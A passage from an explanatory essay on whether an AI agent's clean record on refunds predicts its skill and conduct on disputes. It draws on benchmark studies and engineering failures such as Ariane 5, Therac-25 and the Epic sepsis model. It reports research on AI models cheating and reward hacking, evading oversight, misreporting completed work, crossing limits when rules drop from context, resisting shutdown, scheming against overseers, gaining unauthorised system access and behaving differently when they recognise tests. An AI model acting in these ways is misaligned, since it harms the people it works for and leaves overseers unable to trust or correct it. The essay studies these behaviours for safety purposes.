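Suppose the AI succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks. After one success on a particular task, it has an 83% chance of succeeding on that task again, but still only a 50% chance of succeeding on a different task of similar length. Repeating the same few tasks can therefore make a track record look better than it should, as it did for the telecom agent.

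The tools and settings around a model also affect its performance. OpenAI raised its GPT-5.6 model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, by changing two settings, one of which let the model keep its reasoning from earlier steps. An agent's owner can't assume that it will do as well after moving to different software, even if the model and the task stay the same.

### From work that is easy to check to work that needs judgement

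Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can grade. Developers can also train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, so skill may have grown fastest where it is easiest to measure. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but they are a reason for caution when widening an agent's job from refunds, where a payment is either right or wrong, to disputes, where the agent may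 have to decide whose account is more believable.

The commentator Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares benchmark estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, with estimates based on internal data from OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

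Critics object that some of the tasks employees give to agents may be impossible. This could make a large difference, because an agent can fail only 20% of tasks and still meet an 80% standard. If 15% of requests were impossible, METR's average slope implies that the measured horizon would be about five times shorter. That would explain a substantial part of the 33-fold gap. The rest could come from messier work, or from errors in the benchmark estimates, which Naam derived from Epoch AI's index.

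### When the task stays the same but the inputs change

An agent may also meet unfamiliar examples of a task it already does, such as refund requests in another language. Researchers have often found a strong correlation between performance on familiar and unfamiliar examples under this kind of distribution shift.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested many models, mostly on recognising images. They measured each model's accuracy on data like its training data and on data that differed in some way. Models that did better on the familiar data also did better on the different data, so reliably that the results lay close to a line on a graph. The pattern held for satellite images, wildlife photographs and standard collections of everyday objects, and across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

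An owner could use such a line to predict how a new agent will do. Suppose the shop has already tried three agents on refund requests in English and Spanish:

| Agent | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 80% |
| Second | 94% | 86% |
| Third | 98% | 92% |

A fourth agent with 96% accuracy in English should get about 89% right in Spanish. Even if that prediction is very reliable, the agent would fail about 11% of the time instead of 4%, so a strong correlation does not mean performance stays the same. The owner also needed Spanish results from earlier agents to make the prediction.

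Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations in some cases, including certain artificial image distortions and a collection of medical tissue samples. They suggest that the correlation's strength depends on how the shift changes the relationships between features of the data.

The correlation can even reverse if the best models on familiar data rely on a shortcut. Suppose several agents use two clues to spot fraudulent refund requests. The customer's purchase history gives the right answer 80% of the time in any shop. Their email provider gives the right answer 95% of the time in the old shop, where one group of fraudsters all use the same provider, but only 40% in a new shop.

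| Share of decisions based on the email provider | Accuracy in the old shop | Accuracy in the new shop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 83% | 72% |
| 80% | 92% | 48% |

The agent with the best record in the old shop is the worst choice for the new one, and a longer record from the old shop would only make the owner more confident in the wrong agent. But the owner could find the problem by testing the agents on 30 requests in the new shop, where we should expect the first agent to judge 24 correctly and the last only about 14.

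### How people generalise from an AI's successes

Most owners will watch an AI do some tasks and form an impression of what else it can do, rather than calculate any of these correlations. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people form such impressions.

Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from school subjects and law to logic puzzles.

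For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other. When people did change their estimates, they were consistent enough that a small language model trained on the survey could predict the changes fairly well. The model put the average chance that someone would revise an estimate higher after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

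After seeing an AI answer one question, people often misjudged how it would do on another. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, solved an economics problem and then got some basic arithmetic wrong. It kept track of which positions three friends were playing in a soccer match, then failed at an almost identical problem. People who saw the first answer in each pair became more confident that the model would get the second right.

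Vafa and colleagues then compared people's predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for someone willing to use a model on any question it seemed more likely than not to get right, but worst for someone who required 99% confidence. They conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

The evidence for that reversal is thin. At the 99% level, the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the researchers estimated them from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the order could be partly due to chance. The scores also show that people were poor at predicting where a model would fail. At this level, a score nearly equals the average chance people gave a model of being wrong on the questions it got wrong. On those questions, people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, about 61%.

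The study also shows how a more capable model can have a worse record. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user notices this and gives it nothing else. Another model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Its user concludes that it is good at all maths and gives it equal amounts of all three. The second model fails a third of its tasks while the first fails none, even though the second can do everything the first can and more. In the formula for failure probability, a user's impression of a model helps to determine p(x), the mix of tasks the model receives.

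Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make such errors because they judge AI by what is hard for humans. People then take success at a difficult task as a sign of great ability, and failure at an easy one as a sign that the AI is useless. In laboratory experiments, this habit predictably distorted people's beliefs about AI and could lead to poor decisions about when to use it.

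How hard a task is for humans can be a poor guide to whether AI can do it, even in programming, where AI is strongest. METR looked at a benchmark of freelance programming jobs and found that a job's price did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could complete it. An agent that completed $1,000 jobs might still have struggled with $100 ones.

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Some of its answers were as uninformative as others but less like what a person might have said, and seeing these significantly reduced people's trust in the AI and their later use of it. So people can also trust an AI too little, if it fails in a way that looks stupid but isn't evidence about its other work. *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings* (Raux, 2024) describes the design of such a study, in which people first rate how reasonable a chatbot's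 misunderstandings seem, and potential users then see different kinds of conversation.

A related laboratory experiment, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose when making decisions for a user. The average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. These studies all used models that are now old, and Vafa and colleagues expect people's judgement to change as they learn more about AI.

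Experience with a particular system may not correct the error, though. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. The benchmark data suggest that this is a reasonable starting assumption, but it is a mistake to keep relying on it once an agent has shown a specific weakness.

The refund agent's owner could guard against this by writing down a forecast of the agent's accuracy on disputes before it tries any. If the forecast is 95% and the agent gets only 22 of its first 30 right, the owner can see that the impression was wrong, and staff have eight mistakes to correct.

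## Does good conduct in one setting predict good conduct in another?

A forecast of how many disputed charges the agent will get right covers only its skill. The owner also needs to know whether an agent that stayed honest and within its limits on 3,000 refunds will do the same on disputes. Skill benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73, but no comparable figure is well established for conduct. Researchers have, however, measured how often models misbehave when their tasks, training or surroundings change.

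### Skill without the intended goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple game-playing agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, an expert bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, and kept losing points even as it skilfully avoided obstacles.

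The agent was rewarded correctly in training, earning points only for reaching the right spheres, and it could observe its losses during the test. But following the bot and finding the right order had earned the same points throughout training, so nobody could tell from a perfect training record which of the two the agent had learned.

The agent that followed the wrong bot kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal. This is goal misgeneralization, as in Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal was to please its sponsor. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary loss of skill. Getting stuck was less harmful, because an agent that does nothing usually scores about zero, while the one that followed the wrong bot scored well below that.

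The refund agent might have the same problem. If all 3,000 refund requests were valid, an agent that applies the shop's policy would have the same record as one that gives customers whatever they ask for. If 40% of disputed charges are unfounded, the second agent will wrongly pay all of those.

More varied experience can prevent this. In another of the games, agents collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step rounds had almost always had monsters around, and they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step rounds had experienced monster-free periods, and they switched to collecting apples. Varied tests can also reveal the problem, so the owner would learn more about the agent's goal by testing it on 50 unfounded refund requests than on another 3,000 valid ones.

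Language models can make similar mistakes. The researchers showed Gopher, an early DeepMind model, ten sums, each with two unknown values that it had to ask the user for. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?"

### How misconduct spreads

Training a model in one kind of misconduct can change its behaviour elsewhere. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment.

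A forum post, *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, reports a similar effect for reward hacking (getting a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task properly). The experimenters trained models to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm. Successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. In another version, they trained models to cheat where nobody was checking, and cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%.

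The tasks were artificial and had similar structures, so the habit didn't have to carry over to very different ones. The experimenters also taught it deliberately, but developers can teach it by accident if their training rewards exploiting a loophole. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports August research from Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

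Minor cheating is therefore a worse sign than the harm it causes would suggest. If the refund agent sometimes marks a request as complete before paying it, customers might wait only an extra day for their money. The owner should still hesitate to let it handle disputes, where a false record could do much more harm.

If bad habits can spread, good ones may too, though there is less evidence that they do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites work on training models to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering. Models with this training were harder to trick into harmful answers, and in a separate study they showed much less covert misbehaviour. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saying that training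 techniques, "including alignment training", substantially shape how much a model cheats. These findings do not show how far a particular good habit will spread.

### What models say and what agents do

Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking found that good behaviour in one setting does not always carry over to another. The researchers gave a misaligned model standard safety training, which rewards the answers people prefer. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, the model then behaved well in chat tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent.

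Anyone who tested that model only in chat would have thought the training had worked. In one respect the training had made things worse, because it removed the warning signs from where people were most likely to look.

Anthropic treats misalignment that appears only in some contexts as a separate risk. In its August risk report, it argues that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. For misalignment limited to certain contexts, it argues only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

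Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, like a personality questionnaire, without having it act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of asking an AI whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced the next day. A real agent in that position might instead receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy and an email about tomorrow's upgrade. It would have to work out that the upgrade meant its replacement, and it would not be given a list of options.

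The paper also cites studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat, but agents built on the same models often carried them out. It calls this evidence preliminary, and the paper itself is an argument rather than an experiment. Questionnaires may still be informative, but an owner who wants to know what an agent will do should observe it carrying out tasks.

Asking the agent afterwards doesn't work well either. After tests in which models had tried to cheat, UK AISI asked them whether they had done anything prohibited. The models didn't consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

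Agents can also be wrong about whether they finished a job. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts and control of their own computers, often trying to make them fail. Several times an agent reported that it had completed a task when the computer's records showed otherwise. One agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program to protect a secret, but it didn't properly check that the secret was gone. The refund agent's owner should therefore base the agent's track record on data from the payment system, not on the agent's own reports.

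### When the rules drop out of view

In September 2026, Ying, Wu and colleagues at Tencent tested how well agents stay within their limits during ordinary office work. In *The Missing Boundary*, they ran five models through 1,800 simulated tasks in 16 kinds of work, from sorting email to restoring databases. Each task was legitimate, and the agent could always complete it or stop safely without breaking a rule.

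The researchers varied whether the agent could take a forbidden action and whether its limits were still in view. Software often summarises the earlier part of a long task, because a model can take in only so much text at once. In half the runs, the researchers deliberately left the limits out of the summary. These are the results for the first six kinds of work, with 300 runs in each cell:

| | No forbidden action possible | Forbidden action possible |
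|---|---|---|
| Limits in view | 0% of runs crossed a limit | 9% |
| Limits missing | 0% | 55% |

In the other ten kinds of work, agents whose limits were missing crossed them in 62% of 250 runs. When the researchers restored the limits and changed nothing else, no agent crossed them in another 250 runs. Agents also stayed within their limits in all 100 runs where the summary included them, so summarising itself wasn't the problem.

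One of the ten was customer refunds. When the limits were missing, agents transferred refund money without authority in 12 of 25 runs.

These results mostly show what agents do when they don't know their limits, since an agent can't disobey a rule it no longer has. But models differed greatly in how cautious they were. Across the ten kinds of work, the best model crossed a limit in 30% of its 50 runs and the worst in 92%.

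Models that were more cautious in the first six kinds of work also tended to be more cautious in the other ten. Across the five models, the correlation between their rates in the two groups is about 0.9 when we compare runs with the same time pressure and missing limits. This is unusually direct evidence that conduct carries over between kinds of work. However, with only five models, the true correlation could be as low as 0.2, and the test format stayed the same.

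The clean result also calls for some caution, because the 250 runs with restored limits were five attempts at each of 50 combinations of model and task. If we count combinations instead of runs, as with the telecom agent, the true rate of violations could still be almost 6%.

The refund agent might settle a refund in three messages, but a dispute can last weeks. Its clean record may therefore not include any case long enough for the software to summarise. The owner could repeat the agent's limits at every step, which takes almost no effort, or enforce the important ones in ordinary code.

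### Work an agent can't finish honestly

Telling models the rules doesn't always stop them from cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions. Under the basic instructions, 37% of apparent successes came from cheating. Models searched for published solutions or read the answer from the testing system. Under the strictest instructions, which listed prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed challenges by cheating. A stricter prompt increased cheating in four models.

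UK AISI found that every model it tested for cheating cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates over 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

Clear rules worked much better in the office tasks than in the hacking challenges, probably because the office agents always had an acceptable way to finish. In the hacking challenges, models solved only about a quarter of the tasks honestly on average, so cheating was often their only way to pass. Opus 4.5 likewise cheated in 35% of impossible programming tasks.

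A record of easy work is weak evidence of how an AI will handle this kind of temptation. Suppose the refund agent cheats on a fifth of the tasks it can't complete honestly and never on any others. If one refund in 1,000 is such a task, its first 3,000 refunds will include about three, and there is a 51% chance that it won't cheat on any of them. If one dispute in ten is such a task, we should expect it to cheat on 20 of its first 1,000 disputes.

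The owner could test whether the agent reports problems by giving it some disputes it can't settle, for example because the delivery record is missing. If it does, the owner has evidence that thousands of routine refunds can't provide, because those give the agent no such problem to report.

Cheating also won't show up in a track record unless somebody looks for it. Kouremetis notes that an earlier audit of logs from Cybench, a well-known set of hacking challenges, found cheating in only 0.3% of them. The models and instructions differed, but a gap this large suggests that some records look clean because nobody examined them closely.

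### Whether safety tests agree

If conduct were a general trait, models that did well on one safety test should do well on others. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on four tests. One measured whether agents carried out harmful requests, and another measured whether they broke rules to meet performance targets. The other two, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email.

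The four tests' rankings agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

But the AgentDojo scores look wrong. The paper reports that every attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on AgentDojo and none succeeded on InjecAgent, although both tests measure the same weakness. The AgentDojo column may be inverted, so that 100% means the model resisted every attack. Flipping it would raise the agreement between the four rankings to roughly 0.5. It would also move Grok 4.20 from safest to least safe on AgentDojo, leaving it last or second to last on all four tests. Until someone checks that column, I wouldn't rely on this study to show that safety tests disagree.

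The Grok family has a poor record elsewhere too. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether models exploit loopholes in eight settings, some unrelated to coding. All the leading models did so, and Grok 4 had the highest rates. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 97% of trials. Different researchers using different tests found problems in the same family of models, so bad conduct seems to carry over at least to some extent.

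A small change of setting can still matter more than the choice of model. In another study that Li and colleagues describe, removing one tool cut the rate at which agents schemed against their overseers from 59% to 3%. Li and colleagues also found that 34 of the 40 safety tests they reviewed take place in sandboxes (simplified, closed environments), and that nobody has checked any of the 40 against real incidents.

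### How much the developer's name helps

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, each model goes through 25 scenarios, with five attempts at each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted something another team was still using and didn't report it.

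| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Astra and Fable 5.2 are about equally capable on Epoch AI's index, but Astra's cheating rate is 0.8% and Fable 5.2's is 4.1%. This fivefold gap might suggest that conduct depends on much more than general ability, though the gap itself is uncertain. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in one run in five of a single scenario and never in the other 24. Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and its true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between these models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large for this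 uncertainty to explain.

The developer is a weak guide to how often a particular model cheats. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, but models from the same developer could differ widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. An owner who is choosing a model or accepting an upgrade should check the results for that exact version.

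The tracker also gives some evidence that good conduct goes together across different tests. Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The order is the same in every column, though three models are too few to prove much. It doesn't hold on every test, since Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection. The refund agent receives customer emails that could contain hidden instructions, so its owner might reasonably care as much about that test as about the one for cheating.

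### Incidents on real systems

A few tests have accidentally shown how models behave when their actions affect other people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents, but it missed some transcripts, including those from the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

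The search that found four cases in 481 million included many kinds of training and testing, and most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The rate was much higher in a test that did provide the opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking challenge in which AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The true rate in such a test could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

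Neither figure is an estimate of the risk to ordinary customers. In both cases the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models, and few customers ask an agent to break into a network.

The contrast does show why an owner should count opportunities for misconduct, not just tasks. Perhaps only 12 of the 3,000 refunds gave the agent a chance to gain something by breaking a rule, such as closing a difficult case faster. Even if it behaved well in all 12, it might misbehave in up to 22% of such situations.

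### When a model recognises a test

In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. Claude may therefore have done things it would not have done if it had known the systems were real. This makes the incidents weaker evidence of willingness to harm people, although they did affect real organisations.

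People usually worry about the opposite case, in which a model recognises a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. Suppose a model cheats on 2% of tasks when it suspects a test and on 10% when it doesn't. Its measured cheating rate will be 6% if it suspects half of its tests and 2.8% if it suspects nine-tenths. In real use, the rate could be 10% in both cases.

The size of the real effect is uncertain. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, in the experiment described earlier, the model became only modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. *Why do models task game* also found that a model's beliefs about its situation can affect its conduct. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro exploited a loophole depended on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's capability, and on whether it would get points for partial success.

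Models can also suspect they are being tested but misunderstand what the test measures. Forkast describes an Apollo Research evaluation of whether a model, apparently OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, would deliberately underperform. In about 70% of the samples where the model tried to adapt to what it thought was being measured, its guess was completely wrong. Its results in those samples showed neither its normal behaviour nor a successful deception, so the score is hard to interpret.

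The refund agent's owner can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. Staff could put old disputes into the agent's normal queue, in the usual format and among genuine requests, and have the payment system hold any money the agent tries to send. If the agent behaves worse on these disputes than it did in the developer's tests, the owner should trust the results from the queue over the developer's.

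## What happened when earlier systems were moved to wider use

The refund agent's owner could also look at what happened when other people gave a successful system a wider range of tasks. Forecasters call this reference-class forecasting. They start with similar past cases and only then consider the details of the present one.

### How the method works

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 that forecasts should use the results of similar projects, which people tend to ignore in favor of the details of their own. Kahneman later described a team he was on that expected to write a school textbook in about two years. One member, a curriculum expert, then recalled that around 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished the book after eight years.

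A forecaster first chooses a class of past cases and finds out how widely their results varied. The next step is to make an ordinary estimate for the new case and ask how well such estimates have predicted results before. If estimates and results vary by about the same amount, the adjustment is:

adjusted forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates and past results. Suppose the owner expects the agent to settle 95% of disputed charges correctly, but similar agents averaged 80% when they started on disputes. If r is 0.4, the adjusted forecast is 86%. The formula works like the insurers' credibility weight, but it discounts a person's estimate instead of a short record.

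Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, helped turn this into routine practice. In 2004 he and his colleagues used the costs of past rail projects to advise the British government on budgets. They recommended adding 40% to a rail project's estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. An AI agent's owner would want the same kind of information, including how badly the worst fifth of comparable expansions went, but nobody seems to have collected it.

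### The reference class problem

Any case belongs to many classes, and those classes can have very different success rates. The logician John Venn described this difficulty in the nineteenth century, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem. For example, moving the agent to disputed charges is a case of reusing software in a new setting, of promoting a good worker, and of giving a language model a second task in the same shop.

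Forecasters can't use statistics to settle which reference class is right. A narrow class resembles the new case more closely but may contain only two or three examples. Broadening it adds examples, but they may not be relevant. Forecasters have to judge which similarities affect the result, which requires some idea of how the system works.

### Two machines with good predecessors

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 because guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4 could not convert an unusually large number. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that the number came from a calculation that aligned the guidance system before lift-off and had no purpose afterwards.

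Ariane 4's engineers let the calculation continue into the flight so that they could quickly restart a countdown that stopped in its last seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the developers kept it. The Inquiry Board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4, in which case the fault remained because of the software's good record.

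Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error. They protected four. To limit the computer's workload, they left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they thought those values would stay within safe limits. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the software's requirements, and the Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against that flight path.

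Engineers could have fed the guidance unit simulated signals for the planned flight on the ground, which would have revealed the fault. They had intended to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but dropped this in 1992. The Inquiry Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

The Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, also had predecessors. Leveson, in *Safeware*, describes how its designers relied on the computer to monitor the hardware and did not duplicate all the existing hardware safety mechanisms. Some of the software came from earlier machines. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the older Therac-20 contained the same software error that caused the overdoses at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, but hardware interlocks limited the consequences. (An interlock is a device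 that physically prevents a dangerous action.)

The Therac-20's safety record reflected the software and the interlocks working together. When the manufacturer removed some of the interlocks, it had no record of how the software performed without them. At a centre in Chicago, a Therac-20 had repeatedly blown fuses and shut down whenever a new class of students began using it, then worked normally for months. People connected this with the software only after the Therac-25 accidents.

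The refund agent's clean record may depend on a payment limit in the same way. If the limit has blocked 40 payments in the past year, those payments are the best evidence of what would happen without it.

### Medical AI in unfamiliar hospitals

IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then applied the Watson name and some of the technology to cancer care. The quiz had tested whether Watson could find a short factual answer in a large amount of text, but an oncologist has to interpret an incomplete medical record and choose between treatments that experts may disagree about.

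MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, spent about $62 million on an IBM Watson project and shelved it without using it to treat patients. IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described some of Watson for Oncology's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. According to the documents, this was partly because it had been trained on a small number of invented patients instead of real cases.

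How often doctors agreed with Watson's cancer treatment advice varied greatly between hospitals and diseases. Doctors in Bengaluru agreed with it for 93% of their breast cancer patients. At a Chinese hospital, agreement was 96% for ovarian cancer but only 12% for stomach cancer. Disagreement doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, and the Chinese researchers thought that differences in the drugs doctors used were partly responsible. But a hospital that had tried Watson only on ovarian cancer would have had no warning that agreement could be so low for stomach cancer.

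Watson's quiz victory is a poor example of how a track record alone can mislead people, because so much of the system changed before it was used in clinics. The clinical version inherited mostly the quiz system's reputation. People may make the same mistake with an AI agent if they trust a new product because the developer's last one won a mathematics competition.

The refund agent's situation is more like that of the sepsis model sold by Epic, which supplies medical-record software to many American hospitals. The model does the same job in every hospital, warning staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic built it using about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. Its reported accuracy was 0.76–0.83, which is the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random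 guessing would score 0.5.

Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model on more than 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in 2021. It scored 0.63 on a measure of how well it distinguished patients with sepsis from those without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the alert threshold they studied, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

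A later Michigan study found that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when it could use data from their whole stay, but only 53% of the time when it was limited to data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Some of its apparent skill may have come from data showing that doctors already suspected an infection. As with the Therac-20, people had credited the software with results that depended on things outside it. In 2022 Epic began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

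### Waymo's expansion to new cities

The best-documented success is Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The table gives Waymo's figures for crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault.

| City | Service began | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
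| Phoenix | 2020 | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 2022 | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 2024 | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 2025 | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Human drivers' rates differ by a factor of more than three across the five cities, while Waymo's all lie between 0.52 and 0.86. Predictions based on Waymo's Phoenix rate would have been about a third too low for Los Angeles and Atlanta, and closer for the other two cities. Few systems have a record this consistent across places where human results vary so much.

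The newest cities have short records. Atlanta's rate is based on only about seven crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles, though even 1.7 is far below the human rate. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths are rarer still. Waymo reports 95% fewer of them than human drivers would have had, which implies about three instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be as low as about 85%.

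Performance doesn't seem to have worsened as the service grew. Between its March and June figures, Waymo added about 25 injury crashes over 51 million miles, or 0.5 per million miles, compared with an average of 0.71 up to March. Some of that improvement could be chance.

Waymo is not a neutral source, and it has to adjust the figures for human drivers to compare them with its own. For example, it raises its count of human drivers' injury crashes because about a third of them go unreported. Without this correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

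The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, almost the same as the company's own figure. They had 68% fewer crashes overall, counting all those that a person would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

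The IIHS results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but Waymo had driven relatively few miles there. An owner judging the Austin expansion from those early results alone could have learned very little.

These results are good evidence that a driving system can drive well in new cities, but weaker evidence that a track record was enough to justify the expansion, because Waymo also relied on other evidence. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Waymo uses its crash data to check decisions it has already made through a safety case.

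### Problems that the crash rates did not show

Waymo's expansion to freeways went much less well. It began offering freeway rides to the public in late 2025. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company paused them in May 2026 because cars were driving into construction zones. In June it filed a recall that described more than a dozen such incidents, and it resumed freeway service later in the year.

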